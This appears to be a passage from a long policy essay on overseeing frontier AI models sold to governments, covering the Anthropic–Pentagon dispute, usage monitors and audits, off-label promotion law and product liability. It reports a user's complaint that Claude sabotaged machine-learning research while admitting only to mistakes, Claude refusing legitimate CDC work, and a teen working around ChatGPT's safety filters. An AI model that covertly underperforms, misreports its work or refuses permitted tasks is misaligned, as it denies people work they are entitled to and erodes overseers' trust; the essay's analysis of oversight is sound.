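| Engineers on site | Whatever the agency lets them see | Nothing without the agency's agreement | The agency, which grants access |
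| Audits | Past misuse, if the records are complete | Only a repeat | The agency, unless the auditor has a legal right to the records |
| Ending the contract | Nothing | New versions and support, but not a copy already running | The provider, though the agency can find another supplier |

### Contract terms and the right to leave

Anthropic is known to have questioned only one Pentagon use of Claude, in a conversation with the software vendor Palantir. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives details from the appeals court's opinion. News reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked the conversation to the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and described the company as uneasy about Claude's part in it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Emil Michael, the under secretary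 who negotiated with the company, wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Most providers won't ask a partner about a possible breach if they can lose their contract for asking.

A provider with proof of a breach could sue, but secrecy might defeat the case. In 2011 the Supreme Court declined to settle a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft because the arguments depended on military secrets, and it left both sides where they were when the suit was filed.

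The provider could also end the contract. In the Anthropic statement of 26 February, Amodei promised that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, the models would stay available on the company's proposed terms "for as long as required" to avoid disrupting operations. The promise was responsible, but it gave up the threat of a sudden exit. The next day, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would have to provide up to six more months of service anyway. Ending a contract is a strong threat only when the customer has no other supplier, and the Pentagon soon had agreements with eight other companies.

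### Refusals, monitors and engineers

A model trained to refuse certain uses can still refuse them on a sealed network with nobody from the provider present. But it can base a refusal only on the information it receives. Matching two lists of names may be ordinary intelligence work or part of a programme to monitor Americans, depending on whose names they are and why the agency has them. The provider also does not learn that the model has refused.

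Automatic monitoring works best when the provider runs the service. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users this year after noticing activity that resembled bioweapons work. Anthropic does not know whether they were trying to make a weapon. Blocking users on suspicion is defensible for a public service with many anonymous customers, but an army could not accept it from a supplier during an operation.

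Anthropic cannot read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records or the prompts. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, did not identify anyone who reads them. The monitor could still help an auditor decide which requests to examine first.

OpenAI described a stronger arrangement when it announced its Pentagon deal in February 2026. Its models would run only in the cloud, the company would run and update its own classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests), and cleared OpenAI engineers would work alongside officials. Outsiders cannot check how much of this happens, and Senator Warren was still asking for the contract language in July. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can block a system they depend on, so a classifier under OpenAI's control could probably flag a request but not stop it.

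Engineers on site might notice misuse that no classifier would, because they hear what the work is for. But secrecy rules would keep them from telling managers who lack clearance, and their employer may not want to hear about it. In March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff they might approve of one military operation and not another but didn't "get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt.

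### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the opposite problem in 2025, when commercial Claude refused legitimate work. Lin did not describe the prompts, but an epidemiologist's routine question about how a pathogen spreads, for example, could look alarming if it came from an anonymous account.

Anthropic still called the problem "almost resolved" in an email during the contract talks that began in December. Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that it was unhappy with the repair.

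If an intended-use specification had named the general public as the model's users, the CDC would have had warning before adopting it. Anthropic already allows itself to tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, which is the right remedy for this kind of mismatch. This remedy is harder to apply on a classified network because officials would have to tell the company which requests the model had refused, or write unclassified examples that trigger the same refusal.

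### The Pentagon's fear of hidden limits

The undisputed evidence in California contradicted Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. It also contradicted his fear that the model could "drift" as the company added new data, because a deployed Claude model does not change. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* reports that Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit appeals court it had no "kill switch".

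The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a model before delivery, whatever the contract said. If so, signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed the danger. Lin counted this against the claim that the Pentagon acted only because Anthropic refused to sign. The same concern would apply to every company that signed.

It is reasonable to fear that providers of frontier models in general might covertly limit them. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over silent downgrades in Claude Fable 5, a commercial model. A company spokesperson said the restrictions kept Claude from helping foreign adversaries get more out of their chips and did not affect "the vast majority" of coding and machine-learning work. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) recounts a user's complaint in November that Claude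 sabotaged machine-learning research and admitted only to mistakes. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades such answers while the model is running, but said it had "limited some AI research skills in training" for Fable 5.2.

Neither case involved Claude Gov or military work. But a customer who gets bad code from a model can't easily tell whether the model made an error or the provider limited it on purpose.

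Lin was not persuaded that the Pentagon faced this danger from Anthropic, because the Pentagon offered no evidence that its own tests of each Claude model would miss a hidden change. The Pentagon had also audited its existing Anthropic software for intrusions and did not claim to have found any.

The D.C. Circuit was more worried about the next version. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas responded to the kill switch point by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

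Lin's argument is stronger for the model already in use, and Katsas's is stronger for later ones, because an army that never upgraded would fall behind. Testing each new version helps but may miss a limit that rarely applies. If a hidden limit affected 1 request in 10,000, a test of 3,000 random requests would have about a 26% chance of including an affected request. The Pentagon would do better to write test requests on subjects where a provider might object, such as targeting, and compare the new model's answers with the old one's.

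The D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute also affects providers that are open about their limits. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling a product and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, with no bad motive required. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that, under this reading, a contractor becomes a certain risk once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her objection applies to any working means of enforcement, including those outside the model.

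Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also argued that the Pentagon had ignored milder measures, including narrower purchasing decisions and operational controls, according to its outline. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every prime contractor's every use of Claude. Anyone who tried to enforce a specification across the Pentagon's contractors would face the same expense.

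### How medicine handles use after sale

Drug and device makers mostly do not police prescribing. A company that learns of an off-label prescription has no duty to stop it and usually cannot, but it does have to report harm. The maker of an approved drug normally has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious reaction that the label does not mention.

Reporting works because people outside the manufacturer have to tell it what happened. A hospital that learns a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death or serious injury has to inform the manufacturer within ten working days. Claude's provider had no equivalent source of information at the Pentagon. The reporting terms in the sample specification would create one without letting the company see anything else.

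For a few dangerous drugs, the FDA requires the maker to run a programme that restricts who can get them. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, causes severe birth defects, so a pharmacy may not dispense it to a patient who could become pregnant without a recent negative test. The maker pays for the system, but the FDA approves the rules and the pharmacist checks each case. This is a better model for government AI than a supplier's veto, because the company does not choose the restrictions or decide during an operation whether someone has met them.

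### Records the provider does not hold

An agency's system could record each request, the answer, the user and the stated purpose in a log that the unit using the tool cannot edit. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, would keep the log and check samples of it against the specification. The provider would not need access, and nobody reading the log could interrupt an operation.

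The government has tried something similar with surveillance databases. FBI staff can search messages that intelligence agencies collect, without individual warrants, from foreigners abroad. These include some messages exchanged with Americans. Justice Department lawyers review records of the searches. A surveillance court opinion that the government released in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, including some for donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its search rules, and searches about Americans fell sharply. The communications companies that supplied the messages had no part in the reviews.

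The FBI case also shows the weaknesses of an audit. The reviewers worked for the Justice Department, which runs the FBI, and they found the searches after the fact. The public learned the total only because a court included it in an opinion that the government released.

A log of frontier-model use would be much larger. If 500,000 people each made ten requests a day and auditors read a random 1 in 10,000, they would read 500 requests a day. A programme that made 2,000 improper requests a day would appear in the sample about once every five days, and the auditors would still have to recognise the request as improper. An officer who misused the tool twice would almost certainly go undetected. Auditors could improve their chances by also reading the requests with the highest risk scores.

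An inspector general is not fully independent either. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing some operational and intelligence matters, but must notify Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

An outside auditor with security clearance would be further from the chain of command. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, sells no AI models and already has cleared staff who help the Pentagon evaluate weapons tests. But it depends on government funding, so Congress would have to protect its budget and its right to report unfavourable findings.

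AI companies have begun to accept outside evaluators of their work. In a September essay, Amodei supported placing them inside companies because, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Such evaluators might find a limit that a company had trained into its model, but they could not see what an intelligence analyst does with the model after delivery. An agency would still need its own auditor for that.

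The Pentagon already tests models before deployment, and Claude Gov's monitor produces risk scores. There seems to be no public example of an inspector general or outside auditor holding the logs of a frontier model on a classified network. A trial could start with the document-sorting tool, which has few users and a specification narrow enough for an auditor to check. The auditor could tell the company that the tool had failed on a certain type of document, or that staff were using it for decisions the specification excludes, without revealing the documents or the operation. The company could then correct the tool or withdraw the specification.

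## Whether rules against off-label promotion would work for AI sold to governments

A provider that cannot see how an agency uses its model can still control what its own staff tell the agency. Medical law relies heavily on this distinction between use and promotion. Doctors may prescribe a drug off-label, but its maker generally may not send sales staff to persuade them to, and drug companies have paid the US government billions of dollars over off-label promotion.

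### From sales talk to a misbranded drug

No US statute expressly forbids off-label promotion. Prosecutors reach it indirectly, as the judges explain in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Caronia* (2012). (The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont.)

If a sales representative recommends an epilepsy drug for dementia, the FDA can treat the recommendation as evidence of a new intended use. The drug is then misbranded because its label has no directions for dementia. Shipping a misbranded drug across state lines is a crime, with up to three years in prison for fraud. The company can't fix this by adding the directions itself, because the FDA generally has to approve the label's wording first.

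### Caronia and the right to say something true

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative, for a small company called Orphan Medical. Xyrem's active ingredient, GHB, is notorious as a date-rape drug. The FDA had approved Xyrem for some patients with narcolepsy and required its most serious type of warning on the label. In late 2005 a doctor cooperating with investigators recorded Caronia recommending it for fibromyalgia, chronic pain and other conditions, and calling it "a very safe drug". A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug, and the judge sentenced him to a year's probation and 100 hours of community service.

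The Second Circuit threw out the conviction by two votes to one. The majority found that prosecutors had treated the sales talk itself as the crime. The prosecutors mentioned it more than forty times in their closing arguments and never told the jury that it was only evidence of intent. The majority held that the First Amendment does not allow this. It reasoned that a professor could lawfully have told the doctor the same things, and that since doctors may prescribe off-label, the ban withheld information from the people making the decision. A writer for the ACLU thought the ruling "probably right".

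The ruling in United States v. Caronia protects only truthful promotion of approved drugs for lawful uses. The majority also assumed, without deciding, that prosecutors may still use speech as evidence of intent. The government never argued that Caronia had misled anyone, which seems like a missed opportunity, since he had called a drug that can cause seizures, coma and death "very safe".

Judge Debra Ann Livingston, in dissent, thought the jury had properly used the speech as evidence of what Orphan was selling the drug for. She pointed out that a hardware store may sell turpentine, but not as a cure for every pain. She also warned that companies free to promote an approved drug for other uses would have little incentive to seek approval for those uses. Her warning is the strongest reason for restricting promotion, but it applies only where there is an approval process to protect.

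### Amarin and the judge's red pen

The FDA had approved Amarin's drug Vascepa, a purified fish oil, for patients with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of blood fat. Doctors also prescribed it widely for patients whose levels were high but not very high. Amarin had run a trial in this second group, with the FDA's advance approval, and wanted to tell doctors about it. According to the opinion in *Amarin v FDA*, the agency largely conceded that the proposed statements were true but threatened misbranding charges anyway.

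In August 2015 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled for Amarin. He reviewed the company's statements and the FDA's proposed additions, and settled on a text that he considered truthful and not misleading (Arnold & Porter, 2015). The ruling covers that text only "based on the information presently known" (Justia, *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration*, 2015). Crowell & Moring's *FDA Loses Battle to Limit Truthful, Non-Misleading Off-Label Promotion of Approved Drugs* (2015) calls it the first known ruling to protect the off-label promotion of a specific drug.

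The FDA had a scientific reason for its reluctance. Amarin could show that Vascepa lowered triglycerides, but nobody yet knew whether this prevented heart attacks. In a trial of about 8,200 patients reported in 2018, those taking the drug had a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and related events, and a year later the FDA added a heart-disease use to the label. Some researchers think the trial's placebo, mineral oil, exaggerated the benefit. So in 2015, a true statement that Vascepa lowered triglycerides could easily have led a doctor to believe, without proof, that it prevented heart attacks. Similarly, an AI company that gives an army a true score on a reasoning test could lead it to believe something unproven about how well the system would do military work.

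Engelmayer's method would also be hard to repeat for AI. A judge can edit one company's statements about one drug, but could not edit all the slides that AI providers show about models that change every few months.

### The FDA's 2025 guidance

In *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), the FDA tries to tell companies in advance what they may share with doctors about unapproved uses. They may send journal articles, treatment guidelines and textbook chapters, along with their own summaries of them. If a company follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the material by itself as evidence of a new intended use.

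The studies have to be scientifically sound, and disclosing an unreliable study's flaws does not make it acceptable to the FDA. The company should say that the use is unapproved, give doctors the information they need to judge the study's weaknesses, and not use design to draw attention away from bad results. The policy also excludes persuasion unrelated to the science, such as gifts, jingles, celebrity endorsements and pictures of "a basket of puppies".

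According to Ferrarin (2025), in *FDA Off-Label Drug Guidance*, the final version of the FDA's guidance is looser than the draft, which drug companies had attacked partly on free-speech grounds. The guidance is not binding, and in March 2026 the FDA still described it as "not for current implementation" because the White House budget office had not yet ruled on the information the FDA would collect from companies.

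### Large fines and common off-label use

The largest cases involved much worse conduct than Amarin's. The Justice Department announced these three settlements within three years of each other.

| Company | Total paid | Main conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, 2009 | $2.3 billion | Promoted the painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that the FDA had refused to approve on safety grounds |
| Abbott, 2012 | $1.5 billion | Promoted Depakote, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, to nursing homes for agitation in dementia patients, although side effects had forced it to stop a trial in such patients |
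| GlaxoSmithKline, 2012 | $3 billion | Promoted the antidepressants Paxil for children and Wellbutrin for weight loss; also failed to report safety data on a diabetes drug |

Even the $3 billion GlaxoSmithKline paid may not have been enough to deter it. The three drugs at the centre of the case brought in roughly $28 billion over the years it covered, though much of that came from lawful prescriptions.

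Off-label prescribing is also very common. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a 2001 national survey of doctors to match 160 common drugs with the diagnoses for which doctors prescribed them. About 21% of the uses were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Rates vary widely by specialty. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* (2022) cites an estimate that doctors use 50% to 75% of cancer therapies off-label. That is less surprising when many patients have run out of approved options.

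Eguale and colleagues (2016) measured the harm from off-label prescribing by following 46,021 adults in Quebec whose doctors had recorded the reason for each new prescription between 2005 and 2009. Off-label prescriptions had a rate of 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 patient-months, against 12.5 for on-label ones. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk was 44% higher. Off-label uses without strong evidence carried a 54% higher risk than on-label uses, while those with strong evidence were about as safe. The evidence for a use therefore mattered more than whether it was on the label. Some of the extra risk may come from harder cases, since doctors do not prescribe off-label at random.

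Later studies also found that off-label prescribing is common, but their evidence of harm is less clear. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) classified 25% of 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 as off-label, or 44% when considering only the condition the patient had named as the reason for the drug. People with more off-label prescriptions were in worse health, but poor health can also be the reason for trying a drug off-label. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2022), a study of 230 Italian children, found adverse reactions after 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of on-label ones. The odds of an adverse reaction rose steeply for children who took two or more off-label drugs, but these children may also have been the most ill.

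None of these studies compares prescribing with and without a limit on promotion, so they don't show how much off-label use the limit prevents. The limit cannot prevent uses that spread without a sales force. Doctors wrote about 24 million US prescriptions for trazodone in 2019, at least 85% of them off-label, according to *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (2025). Trazodone is an old antidepressant that many doctors prescribe for sleep, and it is a cheap generic, so no company has much reason to promote it. Users of GenAI.mil will likewise find new tasks for a model without encouragement from its provider, so a promotion rule could at best keep the provider from adding to the problem.

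### Engineers who help build the use

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI set up a much closer relationship than a drug representative's sales visit to a doctor. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the Pentagon may give the companies test data for military uses and briefings on missions. In return, the companies provide case studies of "current or likely future" applications, run training, and comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting their kind of product. The two sides also expect to refine models together for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI send engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

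Much of the work AI companies do with agencies is closer to a clinical trial than to a sales visit. A drug company may supply an unapproved drug for a trial, but FDA rules forbid it to promote the drug as safe or effective for the use under study. The same rule would suit a Pentagon prototype. A company's engineers could work with the agency to build a targeting aid and a test set, but the company could not describe the aid as proven until it had passed the test.

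Case studies and strategic advice are harder to defend as research. A case study of a "likely future" application describes something that may never have worked, and a company that advises a customer on how widely to adopt AI has an interest in the answer. Under rules like the FDA's, the company would have to hand over the study behind each success story, including any failures it found.

The most difficult case is when an officer asks an engineer working at a command, "Could it also do this?" Orphan Medical did not let its sales staff answer doctors' questions about off-label uses. They filled in a form, and the company sent the doctor information. But doctors it paid as speakers could answer freely, and one of them told the cooperating doctor about giving Xyrem to patients under thirteen. An engineer on site is both the technical expert and the company's representative, so a strict ban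 on answering would keep the officer from hearing from the person who best knows the model's failures. It would be better for engineers to report what the tests found, say plainly when there are none, and keep a written record of the answer.

The FDA also counts a product's design as evidence of intended use. Under a similar rule for AI, a provider that worked with Pentagon engineers to tune a model for targeting would have declared targeting as an intended use, whatever its sales staff said, and would have to provide evidence to support that use. A badly written rule could make companies afraid to help at all, so the rule should copy the FDA's assurance that sending extra safety warnings does not create a new intended use.

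### A claim that outruns its tests

Suppose the invented company tests its document-sorting tool on 300 important typed documents in Farsi, and the tool wrongly puts six of them in the bottom queue. That is a miss rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the tool meets its 5% limit. The company also tries the tool on 100 important documents in Dari, which the specification excludes, and the tool misses 30.

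A salesperson tells a border agency that the tool "finds 98% of threats in Farsi and related languages". The company's own result for Dari was 70%, so the claim about related languages is false. The word "threats" is also wrong, because linguists graded whether a document was relevant to an analyst's question, which is weak evidence that its author is dangerous. The salesperson does not mention false alarms, which would determine how many innocent travellers the officers stopped.

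If a lawyer cut the claim to "finds 98% of important Farsi documents", every word would match the test, but a border officer who mostly reads text messages could still be badly misled. A version edited in Engelmayer's style would add that the documents were typed, that the users were trained analysts with a linguist to consult, that the tool missed 30 of 100 documents in Dari, and that nobody has tested it on text messages or at a border.

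The border agency could put that statement to use, for example by paying for a test on text messages. If the law forbade the company to mention border work at all, the agency might buy the tool anyway and know less about it. On this point, the Caronia majority's reasoning applies well to AI.

### Laws that already cover false claims

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly causes it to pay a false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Much of the money in the drug settlements came from claims under this law, because government health programmes had paid for prescriptions that were not eligible for coverage. vLex's *Amarin Ruling Solidifies Off-Label Marketing Options* raises the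 question of how such cases fare when the promotion was truthful.

The False Claims Act applies more directly to AI than to drugs, since the government buys the AI product itself. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle claims under the Act that it had sold federal and state agencies video surveillance software with known security flaws, after a whistleblower reported the flaws. The salesperson's claim about "related languages" could lead to a similar case if it helped win the contract and the company knew about the Dari result.

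The Act has two weaknesses here. A statement has to be definite enough to be false, and a phrase such as "enhanced proficiency in critical languages", which Anthropic used to describe Claude Gov, is probably too vague. The false statement also has to be material to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a problem, that is strong evidence the problem was not material. A company could therefore defend itself by showing that officials knew the tool was untested and bought it anyway.

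Contract warranties depend even more on a stated purpose. The government's standard terms for commercial products have long included a promise that the goods are fit "for the particular purpose described in this contract". That promise is clear in a contract for sorting typed Farsi documents, but a contract for any lawful use describes no particular purpose, so the buyer would struggle to prove a breach. The 2025 prototype agreements also fall outside the ordinary purchasing rules, and the parties can negotiate their own terms.

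Consumer-protection agencies have brought the cases closest to the border example. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was built mainly for academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on general text. As in off-label promotion, Workado had evidence for one use and advertised another. A year earlier the FTC settled with Evolv, which sold weapons scanners to schools with claims about AI. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

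In 2024, Texas's attorney general challenged an accuracy claim by Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals generative AI software that summarises patient records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it measured accuracy.

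These cases show that a regulator can police AI claims without an approved label. The FTC requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. But no public case appears to concern a frontier model sold to a defence or intelligence agency, where the sales presentation may be classified and the only witnesses work for the buyer or the seller.

The Pentagon can require vendors to provide evidence about how their models behave. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that an October memo gave purchasing staff templates for requiring vendors to document that their language models comply with President Trump's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The templates include contract wording to enforce those rules. Staff could use the same kind of template to ask how often a model mistranslates Farsi. The memo also says that sellers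 further from the developer may know less, which would be a problem for an integrator making claims about someone else's model.

### Free speech without a label

A rule that copied off-label promotion law would be harder to defend constitutionally for AI than for drugs. The FDA can at least argue that limiting promotion protects its drug approval process, and the majority in *United States v. Caronia* still rejected a criminal ban. Without a comparable process for frontier models, the government would be punishing true statements about lawful uses that never needed approval.

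A law that punished only promotion beyond a declared use would also discourage AI companies from declaring one. A company generally cannot sell a drug without a label, so it gains nothing by refusing to write one. But an AI company can already sell a model without a specification. If it declared no intended use, it could not break the law, while a more careful company that declared its model was for typed Farsi documents could be punished for promoting it for other uses.

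A duty to support claims avoids both problems. A provider or integrator that told a government buyer its system could do a task would have to supply the test results for that task or state in writing that it had none. This duty would apply whether or not the company had written a specification. Courts are generally more tolerant of laws that require sellers to disclose plain facts about their products than of laws that restrict what sellers say, and the Caronia majority suggested disclaimers as an alternative to a ban.

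The government could start regulating vendors' claims without a new law, because it is the customer. It could refuse to consider any performance claim that a bidder did not support with test results, and write the claims it accepted into the contract. If one of those claims proved false, the company would be in breach of warranty and possibly liable under the False Claims Act. The government would have less power over what the company says elsewhere, and the First Amendment would limit its use of contracts to control that speech.

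Vague claims would still escape the rules, as would vague declarations of intended use, so purchasing staff would have to ignore any claim that named no task, users or error rate. They would also need someone who could interpret the test results, and for classified work that person would have to come from inside the government.

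## Who is liable when a model is misused in a foreseeable way

Rules on promotion apply before anything goes wrong. If someone dies after an agency in the United States uses a model outside its stated purpose, who has to pay depends mostly on state law that judges developed case by case. Under that law, a product's stated purpose counts for less than its maker might hope.

### Three kinds of defect

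The law firm Epstein Becker Green defines three kinds of defect over which an injured person can sue a maker. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. A design defect makes the product unreasonably dangerous even when people use it as intended. A failure to warn occurs when the maker knew, or should have known, of a risk and did not adequately disclose it.

The hypothetical document-sorting tool could have any of three kinds of product defect. If a botched installation left an agency with a corrupted copy of the model, that would be a manufacturing defect. The tool might have a design defect if it let officials send its top queue straight to a watch list when a simple block would have stopped them. If the company knew that the tool missed 30 of 100 important documents in Dari and told nobody, the defect would be a failure to warn.

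Strict liability, which does not require proof that the maker was careless, covers only "products", and software may not be one. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, or anything distributed and used in a similar enough way.

A 2020 case tested that definition on a government tool. New Jersey judges consult a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for the score after a man released days earlier allegedly murdered her son. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Judge Krause (2020) agreed with the trial court that the score was not a product, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and guidance is not much like physical goods. The trial judge had also found that the score "merely informs" a judge's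 decision, according to *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), a statement from Arnold Ventures, on the defendant's side. The appeal ruling isn't binding precedent, and a company that sells tools to agencies plainly distributes them commercially, but the company could still argue that a ranked list of documents is only advice.

Courts have been more willing to treat chatbots as products. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who took his own life after allegedly becoming obsessed with its chatbot. The company argued that software is not a tangible good, but a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim in May 2025. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided it. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot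 a “Product”?* (2025), the app could count as a product if the defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. On this reasoning, a complaint that a targeting aid lacked a safeguard would fare better than one that a summary it produced was wrong.

### Foreseeable misuse

A maker can defend itself by showing that the buyer misused the product. In most states this defence fails, or only reduces the damages, if the maker could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. In a 1980 case, a driver who had been drinking died when a tyre that was safe only up to about 85 miles an hour came apart at more than 100. A federal appeals court still held Ford responsible for not giving an adequate warning, because it had marketed the car for its performance and should have expected some buyers to drive it that fast.

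The misuse defence is hard to establish in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The state's standard jury instructions require the maker to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable.

Excluding a use in a specification protects the company less than it seems to. The exclusion warns the buyer, but it also shows that the company foresaw the misuse. Many courts also hold that a warning does not excuse a dangerous design if the maker could reasonably have made it safer. A company that wrote "not for choosing targets" would be in a much better position if it had also built the system without any link to targeting software.

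### The misuse defence in the chatbot lawsuits

The best-known test of these rules for AI is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. OpenAI replied that his death might have resulted from "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. It also said he had broken its terms and worked around its safety filters, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times (The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management (2025) reported.

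"Unforeseeable" is the hardest of OpenAI's five words to defend. According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16. If a jury accepts those figures, the hundred referrals to help could also count against OpenAI, because they would show that the system had repeatedly detected the danger.

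The family also argues that the product was badly designed. It alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week before releasing GPT-4o, and that the model's rules required it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users for clarification. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes this as a common approach, in which plaintiffs attribute the harm to the company's design choices and not to misuse.

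No court appears to have decided whether the misuse defence works for a chatbot. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court brought together 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, but that ruling concerned only whether the federal court should wait for a state case (Daily Journal, 2026).

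In a stalking case closer to this question, a woman alleges that OpenAI owed a duty to the foreseeable victims of users it "knew or should have known" were likely to cause harm. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, sets out this theory, called negligent entrustment. It is the usual claim against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required little of the company and does not indicate whether she would win damages.

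In a Florida suit over a mass shooting at a university, OpenAI argues that it could not have known about the planned attack and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is reasonable when the user is one of hundreds of millions. A company selling to an army would find it harder to make, because the company knows who its customer is and that the customer uses force, even if it cannot see individual requests.

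Companies' documents are also becoming evidence. When an insurer sued over meritless legal filings that someone wrote with ChatGPT's help, OpenAI argued that the insurer should direct its complaint at the people who misuse the product (Sawicki (2026), *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Misuse Is Users' Responsibility*). K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) warns that in such cases a company's terms and disclosures can also show when it recognised a risk. Lawyers expect plaintiffs to ask for system cards, safety evaluations and records of attempts to break the model, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

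No ruling seems to have depended on a system card so far. A card that reports a failure rate could help a company show that it gave a warning, or help a plaintiff show that the company knew about the failures. Neither silence nor general reassurance would be safer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over allegedly unfounded safety claims, including that ChatGPT was "trustworthy and reliable".

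### Warning the person who decides

Drug makers rarely have to warn patients directly. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most states follow, a maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risk. If the doctor ignores the warning, the patient's claim is usually against the doctor. Many courts apply a similar rule to companies that sell chemicals or industrial equipment to expert buyers.

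The rule depends on someone exercising judgement. Courts have refused to apply it to mass vaccination programmes in which no doctor considered each patient. In 1973 the California Supreme Court held that a company could cancel out its printed warnings about an antibiotic by promoting the drug too heavily.

An analyst who has taken the course on the sorting tool and can ask a linguist for help is fairly like the doctor. GenAI.mil, where nobody considers whether the model suits each task, is more like the vaccination queue. A provider that told the Pentagon its model sometimes makes mistakes could not count on 1.7 million users to know which of their tasks those mistakes made dangerous.

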